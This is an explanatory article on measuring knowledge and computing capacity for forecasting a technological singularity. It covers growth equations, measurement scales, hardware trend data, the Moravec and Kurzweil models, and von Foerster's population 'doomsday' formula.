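# Can knowledge, culture and values be measured well enough to forecast a technological singularity?

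## Singularity growth models and what they need from a measure

A technological singularity is a period in which technology grows so fast that its growth can no longer be described in terms of present trends and institutions. The idea goes back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay popularized the term.

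*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) lists nine uses of the word "singularity". They include an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, the midpoint of an S-shaped growth curve, and progress that becomes infinite on a particular date. Several concern growth, and modellers have written equations for them. In these equations, a stock of something (knowledge, technology, intelligence or people) contributes to its own growth. Modellers fit the equation to past data and use it to calculate a date for the singularity.

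Such a date depends on the numbers used to represent the stock. Engineers can count computing hardware in bits and operations per second. Researchers have not agreed in the same way on where a body of knowledge, a culture or a set of values begins and ends, or on the unit in which it grows, so forecasters use proxies, which are quantities they can count in place of one they cannot. For knowledge, they have used world population, scientific papers, lists of inventions, economic productivity and, most recently, the efficiency of AI software. How far they can rely on any of these depends on what the equation requires of its main variable.

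### The growth equation

The simplest family of growth models has one line:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the stock, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the feedback exponent, which expresses how strongly the stock feeds its own growth. With r = 0 there is no feedback, so the stock gains k every year and its graph is a straight line. With r = 1 a stock twice as large grows twice as fast, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. This is exponential growth, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. Exponents between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

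Above 1 the behaviour changes in kind. The time that a small gain in A takes is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that point, and adding up these times from A₀ to some higher level A gives

t = (A₀^(1−r) − A^(1−r)) / ((r − 1)k)

When r is greater than 1, the term with A shrinks towards zero as A grows. The climb to infinity therefore takes only a finite time:

T = 1 / ((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1))

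Mathematicians call T a finite-time singularity. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.05 a year, growth begins at 5% a year. A then becomes infinite after 20 years with an exponent of 2, after 200 years with an exponent of 1.1, and after 400 years with an exponent of 1.05. With an exponent of exactly 1, A keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

For r = 2 the solution is A = 20/(20 − t), a hyperbola. The first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Strictly, only growth of the form C/(T − t) is hyperbolic. Other exponents above 1 give curves with a power of T − t in the denominator, and most writers call those hyperbolic too.

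It is hard to predict the end of such a curve from its early part. After 20 years the stock is 2.72 with r = 1, 2.79 with r = 1.05 and 2.87 with r = 1.1. These figures differ by less than 6%, which a modest error in the count could produce, yet the curve with r = 1 has no singularity and the other two reach theirs two centuries apart.

Modellers rarely assume an exponent above 1. They usually derive it from two processes that feed each other. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, for example, more people produce more technology, and more technology supports more people. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the same step in recent models of AI research. These models start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), in which L is the number of researchers, δ their productivity, λ the returns to adding more of them at once, and β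 the degree to which ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth stays below exponential. If AI systems do the research, labour equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency A of the software, so the exponent on A rises to 1 + λ − β. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a working paper that Alan Chan and co-authors published in September 2026. These values give an exponent of 1.39, which Li and colleagues use only for illustration.

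Growth can also be super-exponential, meaning that it eventually outpaces every exponential, without reaching infinity at any date. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, the stock grows as an exponential of an exponential. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation of this type. In an exchange quoted by Sandberg, he argued that the value of a network with n users grows as n log n, not as n², as a well-known rule of thumb has it. He also found it hard to justify a model in which knowledge grows in proportion to the existing stock raised to a power above 1. Ord warns that rising growth rates can be mistaken for the approach to a singularity. If monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% kept rising in that pattern, the stock would follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

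Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on the growth law at all higher values of A, including those nobody has observed. Ord concludes that data from a finite period can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity unless the modeller makes strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Even if the form is known, the evidence may come late. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every new idea as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and must decide whether the rate is constant or accelerating by one specified amount. If each idea doubles the software's capability, the observer needs nine ideas to keep the error at 5%. In their illustration, the ninth idea arrives after 17.3 months on average, and the singularity is expected after 19 months.

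The continuous equation also ignores the time a real feedback loop takes. Researchers must design a system, train it, and put it to work on the next one, and Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum above zero, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite by then, however large the additions are. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay in their own model. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies report their generation times, which are easier to measure than most quantities in growth models because they require only dates.

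### What modellers make of the infinity

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg includes "infinite progress" among his nine meanings of "singularity" but says that few people, if any, find it plausible. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes it. Li and colleagues report that Chan and co-authors treat infinite progress in finite time as the point where their model breaks down. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, keeps the infinity as an approximation that is useful because it marks a change of regime.

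Some economists draw the opposite conclusion and reject the equations. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argued in 2007 that a plausible account of knowledge must never yield infinite knowledge in finite time and must not have knowledge first appear at a finite date in the past. In the growth equation above, the first condition excludes exponents above 1 and the second excludes those below 1, leaving only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that this requires a highly simplified model to hold for all time. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take as signs of where the theory stops applying. He also cites Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted curves with finite-time singularities to world population and economic data and held that such points "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

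Sandberg's defence is sound but limited, because the model will already have failed by the date it gives the forecaster. How much this matters depends on the exponent. In the example with r = 2, the stock has grown a thousandfold by year 19.98, and it makes no practical difference whether the model fails there or at a millionfold. With r = 1.1, the stock reaches a thousandfold at about year 100, a millionfold at about year 150 and infinity at year 200. A forecaster who announced year 200 would be decades late for any change that people living through it would call a singularity. One who expected the model to fail earlier would need to know the level of A at which it fails, which again requires a measure of A.

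### Whether knowledge has a ceiling

People usually expect growth to stop because resources run out. Expanding into space only postpones this. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that. But Sandberg writes that for growth in "knowledge, culture or pure value", it is less obvious that there is an upper limit or that resources constrain growth strongly. Physics does limit how much information a region of space can hold, but the limit is very high, on the order of 10^43 bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre.

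That remark is cautious, and it falls well short of claiming that knowledge can grow without end. A limit on storage is also a poor guide to a limit on knowledge, since most of what a disk could hold would be noise. Sandberg himself sets out the alternative. Perhaps the universe has finite complexity, so that there are only so many useful facts about nature to discover, and each becomes harder to find as fewer remain. He models this with the logistic equation

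dX/dt = g(K − X)X

where X is what people know, K is all that they could know, and g sets the pace. While X is small, it grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest in absolute terms when X reaches half of K, and afterwards the curve flattens out towards K. On this view the singularity is the midpoint, a historically brief passage from very little technology to nearly all there can be. Other kinds of value might go on growing after knowledge had levelled off.

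Suppose X = 1, K = 1,000, and growth again starts at about 5% a year. After 50 years the logistic stock is 12.0, compared with 12.2 for an exponential with the same start and 17.8 for the curve with an exponent of 1.1. The logistic is still almost ninety years from its midpoint. To predict when the midpoint will come, a forecaster would need K in the same units as X, which would mean counting what nobody has yet discovered. Sandberg's equation shows that a ceiling on knowledge is coherent, but it gives no way to find the ceiling's height from early data.

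### Four demands on the measured quantity

The growth equation makes four demands on whatever number takes the place of A.

A measure needs a boundary, a rule for what belongs to the stock and what counts as one item. Li and colleagues describe a recent case in which this was far from obvious. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal AI model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. Counting manuscripts therefore gives nearly twice the total that counting families does. A day later the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. None of these figures is a count of independent discoveries.

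Forecasts also depend on what counts as one item. In the model of Li and colleagues, progress arrives as separate ideas at random times, and the size of an idea is a free parameter with no direct counterpart in any data. If each idea improves the software by 1%, the singularity arrives after 15.5 to 17.9 months in nine cases out of ten. If each idea is a tenfold improvement and the average starting pace is the same, that range widens to 6.9 to 57 months.

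The second requirement is a unit that stays the same throughout the series. The choice of unit hardly matters, since multiplying every value of A by 100 changes the constant k but not T. A problem arises if the unit changes along the way, for instance if a scientific paper today contains half as much new material as one did a century ago. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model of AI research, Tadepalli (2026) states that the technology level in such equations "has no natural units". He therefore uses ratios of growth rates, such as the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, in which the unit of technology cancels.

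The remedy works only if each growth rate is based on something that can be counted. One of Tadepalli's two rates concerns the share of AI research tasks that machines can perform, but there is no complete list of these tasks, so the share can't be calculated directly. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories of task, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore has to infer the growth rate from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and from an assumption about how research work divides into long and short tasks.

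A third demand is that the measure capture what speeds up further growth, which even a long, precise and easily counted series may fail to do. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation adds up all research effort into one total, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and if he is right, a head count of researchers fails the demand. He applies the same test to computing. His model depends on how efficiently AI researchers can be run once they exist. He notes that estimates of how efficiently they can be trained measure something else, although he uses some of those estimates for lack of better data.

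The last demand is for a scale on which percentage growth has a meaning.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, introduced the classification that most textbooks still use, and three of its levels matter here. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. If judges rank five inventions by importance, the ranking does not show whether the gap between the first and second equals the gap between the second and third, and any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero is set by convention. A ratio scale, such as length or mass, has a true zero, so it also supports statements such as "twice as much" or "5% more".

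Temperature in everyday units shows what an interval scale leaves out. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling. The same rise in Fahrenheit goes from 50 to 68, an increase of 36%. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, uses temperature in the same way to explain why ["n times as warm"]

 has no meaning on an interval scale. Science has little use, *Measurement and Measurement Theory* adds, for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

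Growth models use percentage growth rates, which depend on where a measure's zero point is set. A stock of knowledge that doubles every period might go 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If someone set the zero point too low, so that every value was 10 higher, the series would be 11, 12, 14, 18, 26, with growth rates of 9%, 17%, 29% and 44%. Steady exponential growth would then appear to have a rising growth rate, and a modeller who trusted the figures could fit a feedback exponent above 1 to them. A count of transistors has an obvious zero, but someone has to choose the zero for a society's knowledge or complexity.

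A forecaster cannot make an index a ratio scale by declaring it one. *Basic Measurement Theory*, a chapter in the archive of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, states that the existence of an interval scale does not depend on the experimenter's whims. Whether one exists is a mathematical question, and sometimes a hard one. Someone has to show that relations among the things being measured determine the numbers, as laying rods end to end does for length. Few indices of knowledge or culture come with such a demonstration.

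Even on a proper ratio scale, a growth rate can be ambiguous. Li and colleagues use a feedback exponent of 1.39 and a "doubling time" of 4.5 months, and the same data give three different forecasts depending on what "doubling time" means. If it is the time the first doubling actually takes, the singularity arrives after 19.00 months. If it is the initial growth rate converted to a doubling time as though growth were exponential, the singularity arrives after 16.65 months. If it is the time the stock would take to double if it kept growing at its initial speed, the singularity arrives after 11.54 months.

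### One history on three scales

The choice of scale can change the apparent shape of progress. Here is the doubling stock again, with its base-2 logarithm and the fraction A/(1 + A).

| Period | A | log₂ A | A/(1 + A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.94 |

The first measure accelerates, the second rises steadily, and the third slows down as it nears 1. All three put the five states in the same order, and anyone who has one column can compute the others. None of them is artificial. For example, if A is the odds that a system solves a problem, the last column is the probability that it does.

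Ord finds this ambiguity in the measurement of chess. Elo ratings are based on a player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model, in which a player with three times an opponent's strength has three-to-one odds of winning. Elo is the logarithm of strength, scaled by convention so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in strength, by about 33% a year. Papers that contrast linear progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere may be comparing a logarithmic measure with a non-logarithmic one. Ord leaves open whether there is always a fact about which measure is the natural one.

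He then shows that a finite-time singularity survives this change of scale. The earlier curve with r = 2 passes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 at years 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 and becomes infinite at year 20. Its logarithm passes 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at those times. The logarithm rises more slowly, but it has no upper limit because the curve has none, so it also becomes infinite at year 20. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other. If two measures are similar, a singularity in one is a singularity in the other, at the same date.

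Exponential growth becomes linear under a logarithm, so progress can be super-exponential on one scale but not on a similar one. The feedback exponent also depends on the scale. An exponent of 2 for A becomes 1.5 if someone records A² instead, and 3 if they record the square root of A. These changes preserve only the date T and whether the exponent is above or below 1. An estimated exponent therefore has little meaning apart from the measure used to estimate it.

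On a bounded scale such as A/(1 + A), the history with r = 2 follows 20/(40 − t), which equals exactly 1 at year 20 instead of becoming infinite. Ord calls an infinity that appears under one way of measuring a process and disappears under another a coordinate singularity, a term he borrows from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained infinities at the centre and at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. Physicists took decades to establish that only the one at the horizon came from the coordinates.

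Ord's example is a machine that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Its performance can be measured by its reliability (the percentage of tasks it gets right) or by its mean time between failures. At 90% reliability it fails once in ten tasks, at 99% once in a hundred, and at 99.9% once in a thousand. If reliability reached 100% on some date, the mean time between failures would become infinite, but this would only mean that the machine had stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind, which is possible. Ord sees a similarity to the time horizons that evaluators use for AI systems. He doubts that measures of this type could drive an explosion at all, because the quantity that becomes infinite is a duration, not a speed.

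Any quantity can be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, so a bounded measure in which the infinity disappears does not by itself refute an unbounded one. The unbounded measure matters if it tracks something that can keep having effects as it rises. Computing power might do so, up to a point, but Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might leave an AI system weak in fields where there is no clear way to score an answer.

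### Relabelling and drift

These results show that the forecast date of a singularity does not depend on which of two measures is used, as long as both are unbounded and a fixed formula connects them. The choice between a chess rating and the strength behind it, or between a count and its square root, may well be arbitrary, but this does not make the date worthless, contrary to a common complaint about singularity forecasts.

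Kendiukhov extends this defence by arguing that, although quantitative measures of intelligence are only correlates of what people mean by the word, this is less of a problem in models with a finite-time singularity. If A becomes infinite, it passes every threshold, so nobody needs to agree on which one counts. He measures AI by processor performance. He assumes that performance doubles every 18 months, that the human brain is ahead by a factor of 100, and that AI takes over its own design once it matches the brain. Starting from 2019, catching up takes about ten years and the hyperbolic phase another 2.16, which puts the singularity around 2030. If the comparison with the brain is wrong by a factor of ten, the date shifts by less than five years.

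That robustness has limits. Kendiukhov reports estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, and using the highest estimate instead of the median would make his date about thirty years later. The larger problem is that no fixed formula converts processor speed into intelligence. Kendiukhov admits that equal computing power would not automatically mean equal intelligence, and partly for this reason he treats 2030 as a lower bound.

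If the link between a proxy and the real quantity changes over time, the forecast date of a singularity can shift, or a forecast can show a singularity when none is coming. Suppose knowledge grows at a steady 5% a year, with no singularity ahead, and a forecaster measures it by counting publications. At first each publication carries the same amount of knowledge. Then researchers begin to divide their results more finely, and the number of publications per unit of knowledge rises, slowly at first and by 5% a year after two decades. Over those twenty years, the growth rate of the count climbs from 5% to 10%, and the count increases about four and a half times. A growth equation that matches both rates has a feedback exponent of 1.46 and becomes infinite about 22 years later, solely because researchers changed how they divide their results.

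Critics of a forecast therefore gain more from showing that a proxy has drifted than from showing that another scale was possible, and defenders have to show that the proxy tracked the underlying quantity throughout the data and will continue to do so. World population is the best-known case. Several authors fitted it to a hyperbola, but it has diverged from that curve since about 1970. Sandberg reports a defence of the underlying model by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who proposes that families now have fewer children and invest more in each, so that technology continues to accelerate while population does not. If Heylighen is right, population stopped tracking the quantity that mattered, and testing his proposal would require a measure of what each person contributes.

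## Computing hardware, the quantity that can be counted

Computing hardware comes close to meeting all four demands. Its boundary can be set by listing devices. Storage is measured in bits, speed in operations per second and price in dollars, and all three scales have a true zero. Hardware can also speed up its own growth, because engineers use computers to design computers. But counting it requires conventions, some of which change the measured growth rate.

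### The world's information capacity

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tracked 60 technologies, from books, vinyl records and X-ray films to hard disks and mobile phones. Between 1986 and 2007, computing capacity on general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28%, storage by 23% and broadcasting by 6%. By 2007 people could store 2.9 × 10^20 bytes and carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second on general-purpose computers. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) updated the data, and none of the four growth rates changed by more than three percentage points.

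Storage needed a correction first, because "bit" has two meanings. On a disk, a bit is a place that can hold a 0 or a 1. In information theory, it is the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty, so a video frame identical to the previous one adds no information. Compression software removes such repetition, and it improved greatly over the period. In the second part of their 2012 article, Hilbert and López illustrate this with one megabyte of disk space filled with video. They assume no compression in 1986. The same megabyte could hold 20 times as much video in 1993 and 60 times as much in 2007, when a common format shrank video to a sixtieth of its original size. Its capacity for video therefore grew by more than 21% a year.

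Hilbert and López therefore expressed every year's contents at the size they would have if compressed with the best software of 2007. Better software will change these figures, but for any one kind of content it will change every year's figure by the same factor, so the growth rate will stay the same. Data on compression were so scarce that they made estimates for only four years, spaced seven years apart. That gives three growth periods, which they call the minimum for seeing the basic shape of a curve.

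For computation, the result depends more on which devices are counted. Hilbert and López include phones, game consoles and pocket calculators among general-purpose computers, and in their revised figures the capacity of this group grew by 61% a year. The capacity of processors built into other equipment, such as graphics cards and the controllers in cars and microwave ovens, grew by 86%. General-purpose computers' share of the total fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007. Together, the two groups grew by about 81% a year and doubled every 14 months, compared with 17 months for general-purpose computers alone. The second group is incomplete because Hilbert and López covered only three common types of chip. They note that, in theory, a full inventory would include every dice cup and roulette wheel, since these generate random numbers.

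Instructions per second measure only the hardware. Programmers kept finding faster algorithms, so a 2007 computer could do things that a 1986 computer with the same rating could not, but nobody had statistics on which algorithms the world's computers were running. AI forecasters now try to include such gains in a quantity they call effective compute. Hilbert and López chose instructions per second because data in that unit were plentiful, and they claim no theoretical advantage for it.

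None of these totals measures knowledge. Hilbert and López count a minute of television as equal in bits to roughly 12 million written words, because describing every visible change of colour and movement would take about that many. They also count two copies of the same film separately. They treat the value of information as a separate question, which researchers can study only after someone has counted the bits.

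### Computing since the age of clerks

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist Nordhaus (2007), contains the longest series, with prices and performance for 253 devices. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person who, calculating by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Performance has improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison.

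Nearly all of this gain came after the 1930s. In an earlier version, *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) estimated a gain of perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War and growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. He also found that the price of computing had fallen much faster than official statistics showed.

No single task spans the whole period, so Nordhaus used addition speed for the early machines, formulas combining several features for mid-century ones, and standard test programs, or benchmarks, for recent ones. Ideally he would have weighted each task by its price, but there is almost no information on what people used computers for or what each use was worth. His highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 45, but at 55% a year that is less than nine years of progress.

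The choice of benchmark matters more for dating a change in the trend. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and found that costs kept falling fast, though more slowly after the mid-2010s. Progress slowed around 2005 on one industry body's tests of how quickly a processor finishes a single task, when heat stopped chipmakers from raising clock speeds. On the same body's tests of how many tasks a processor completes in a given time, progress continued at the old pace until about 2015, helped by multi-core chips.

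Even long hardware records do not establish which growth law computing follows. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed six records of storage, transmission and calculation, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. Doubling times shrank in all six, and they could reject a simple exponential. A curve with a finite-time singularity fitted well, but so did two exponentials joined at a break, and a double exponential fitted nearly as well. Neither of these alternatives has a singularity. They also found the margins of error on the fitted singularity dates too wide for a meaningful forecast.

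### Counting AI chips

In *Largest AI Data Center*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the world's AI computing capacity on 31 March 2026 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, this capacity tripled in 2025, which means it doubled about every seven and a half months.

Epoch AI's newest estimate is that the capacity added to the stock each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* describes an earlier estimate of 3.3 times a year, also fitted to quarterly sales. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% range of six to eight months for its doubling time. The earlier trend starts in 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023, when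 additions grew roughly sixfold. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

Part of the count is an estimate. Epoch AI bases its count of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

The unit also depends on a choice of numerical precision. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* converts chips by their highest rated speed on 8-bit numbers, which are coarse but good enough for much AI work. Nordhaus converted to 32-bit operations. If a designer doubles a chip's 8-bit speed and leaves its 32-bit speed unchanged, the new chip counts as two old ones in Epoch's unit and as one in Nordhaus's. An industry that keeps moving towards lower precision will therefore show faster growth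 in Epoch's unit. Both units are ratio scales, but no fixed formula converts one to the other.

### Physical ceilings

Physics puts a limit on each of these quantities. Under the Bekenstein bound, a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Sandberg's figure of about 10^43 bits for one kilogram within one metre comes from this bound. The world's stored information came to about 2 × 10^21 bits in 2007. Growing at 23% a year, it would take about 245 years to reach the limit for that kilogram.

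The best-known limit on computation concerns energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least k_B × temperature × ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Decoder reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so each operation takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules, a hundred million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. The real margin for conventional chips is smaller, because one operation erases many bits. Machines that avoid erasing information could in principle go below the limit.

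Rising costs may halt progress in computing hardware long before physical limits do. Nagy and colleagues cite an investor's estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years.

### Moravec's equations

A hardware trend becomes a forecast of a technological singularity only when someone specifies how computer speed and knowledge feed each other. Vinge's 1993 essay contained no equations for this. The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supplied some. He writes V for computer speed and assumes that it depends on "world knowledge", here X, through

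V = e^X

His reason is that the gains from independent innovations multiply. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a better processor design might double the computation from the same number of circuits, and a better circuit might double the number that fit in a given space. Together they give an eightfold gain in speed. If each innovation counts as an equal step in knowledge, speed grows exponentially with knowledge.

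Suppose people add knowledge at a constant rate, dX/dt = 1. Then X = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. Now suppose that computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, so that dX/dt = V. Since V = e^X, its own rate of growth is V multiplied by dX/dt, and therefore

dV/dt = V²

This is the growth equation with a feedback exponent of 2, so speed and knowledge both become infinite at a finite date.

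In the version that Moravec finds most realistic, people continue at their old pace and computers add to it, so that dX/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(T−t) − 1), with the singularity at time T. If computing speed doubled every 18 months when people worked alone, the singularity comes 18 months after computers begin to contribute as much as people do. Ten years before the singularity, computers contribute only 1% as much as people, and speed grows 1% faster than it did under the old Moore's law, so hardware data from that time would hardly distinguish this model from the old law.

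Moravec thought V = e^X "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger body of knowledge takes more computing. He tried weaker links and still found a singularity with most of them, including V = e^√X. He found none when speed was proportional to knowledge. To his surprise, he did find one with V = X², which would hold if the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. Moravec then worked directly with the growth equation in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) and found a singularity for every exponent above 1.

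### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil set out his own equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁X, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, dX/dt = c₂V. Together these give dX/dt = c₁c₂X, so knowledge grows exponentially. He then multiplies the right-hand side by the resources society devotes to computing, which he assumes also grow exponentially. Knowledge now follows a double exponential, which has no finite-time singularity.

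Kurzweil calls the proportional link conservative because innovations generally multiply one another's effects. He cites CMOS, a type of circuit that is also one of Moravec's examples. The two men therefore agree about how innovations combine, but they choose different equations, and only Moravec's leads to a singularity.

Sandberg questions Kurzweil's assumption that resources grow on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to knowledge. If knowledge also made society richer, and so increased the resources for computing, the exponent would rise above 1 and the model would again produce a singularity. With resources proportional to knowledge, for example, dX/dt is proportional to X². The objection is serious because Kurzweil himself holds that technology drives economic growth.

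Kurzweil argues against exponents above 1 on the grounds that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy seem to be finite. But his own double exponential also exceeds any finite limit at some date. The argument therefore shows that both equations must fail eventually, and it gives no reason to prefer one of them before then.

Kurzweil also cites doubling times for computing power, which he puts at three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle and one year by 2005. If growth is hyperbolic, the doubling time falls in a straight line, and on these figures it would reach zero around 2050. If growth is double exponential, the doubling time shrinks by a constant proportion, so a fall from three years to two would be followed by a fall to about 1.3. Kurzweil's figures are slightly closer to the hyperbola, which he rejects, but three rounded numbers are not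 enough to show which curve is right.

### The exchange rate between speed and knowledge

All these models take computer speed as known and infer knowledge from it. The table starts with the 58% annual growth that Hilbert and López measured, converts it into growth in knowledge at four possible rates, and shows what each rate implies if computers take over the research at a rate proportional to their speed.

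| Assumed link | Growth of knowledge implied by 58% growth in speed | Growth of speed once computers do the research | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = √X | 150% a year | dV/dt = ½ | No |
| V = X | 58% a year | dV/dt = V | No |
| V = X² | 26% a year | dV/dt = 2V^1.5 | Yes |
| V = e^X | The same amount every year | dV/dt = V² | Yes |

The hardware data are the same in every row. The rows differ in how much a given addition to knowledge raises speed, so more precise counts of chips would not help to choose between them.

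The link can still be tested without measuring knowledge. If V = e^X, a fixed research effort yields the same percentage gain in speed however fast computers already are. If V = X, the percentage gain from that effort halves each time speed doubles, and if V = X², it falls by 29%. The research effort behind Moore's law has grown greatly, which suggests that the yield does fall and counts against Moravec's original assumption. A singularity is still possible if computers do the research, because each doubling of speed then also doubles the effort, and growth accelerates as long as the yield falls by less than half per doubling.

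## World population and output as stand-ins for knowledge

People produced all new knowledge until computers began contributing to research a few decades ago, so several modellers have used the number of people to represent knowledge. A head count has a clear boundary, a constant unit and a true zero, but it is less clear that it rises and falls with what people know.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

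Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They began with a contrast between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may cope better with nature and grow faster. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that the growth rate rises with a power of population. Their best fit was

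N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This corresponds to a feedback exponent of about 2.01. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was 7%. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains, and population becomes infinite late in 2026.

The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls on Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day had no significance. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, thinks von Foerster and his colleagues probably chose the date first and fitted the other constants around it.

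Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect the population curve to run to its end. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", and they proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold families to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected some limit to keep population in check.

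The forecast did well for three decades. The table compares the formula with the estimates Kremer later used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, estimate (billions) | Yearly growth over the next decade, formula | Yearly growth over the next decade, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
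| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |

In 1990 the estimated world population was 5.33 billion, still above the formula's 5.03 billion, so Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates the formula's failure to the 1990s. But growth had begun to slow around 1970, when the formula required it to speed up. A forecaster who watched only the total would have noticed the failure about twenty years late. For mid-2023 the formula gave 54 billion people, while the actual population was 8.06 billion. On November 13, 2026, world population was about 8.3 billion, according to the United Nations' 2024 projections.

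### From people to ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had no measure of technology, but they inferred from the smoothness of the population curve that people had always developed enough of it to feed themselves. The economist Kremer supplied a mechanism that gave a reason to treat population as a gauge of knowledge.

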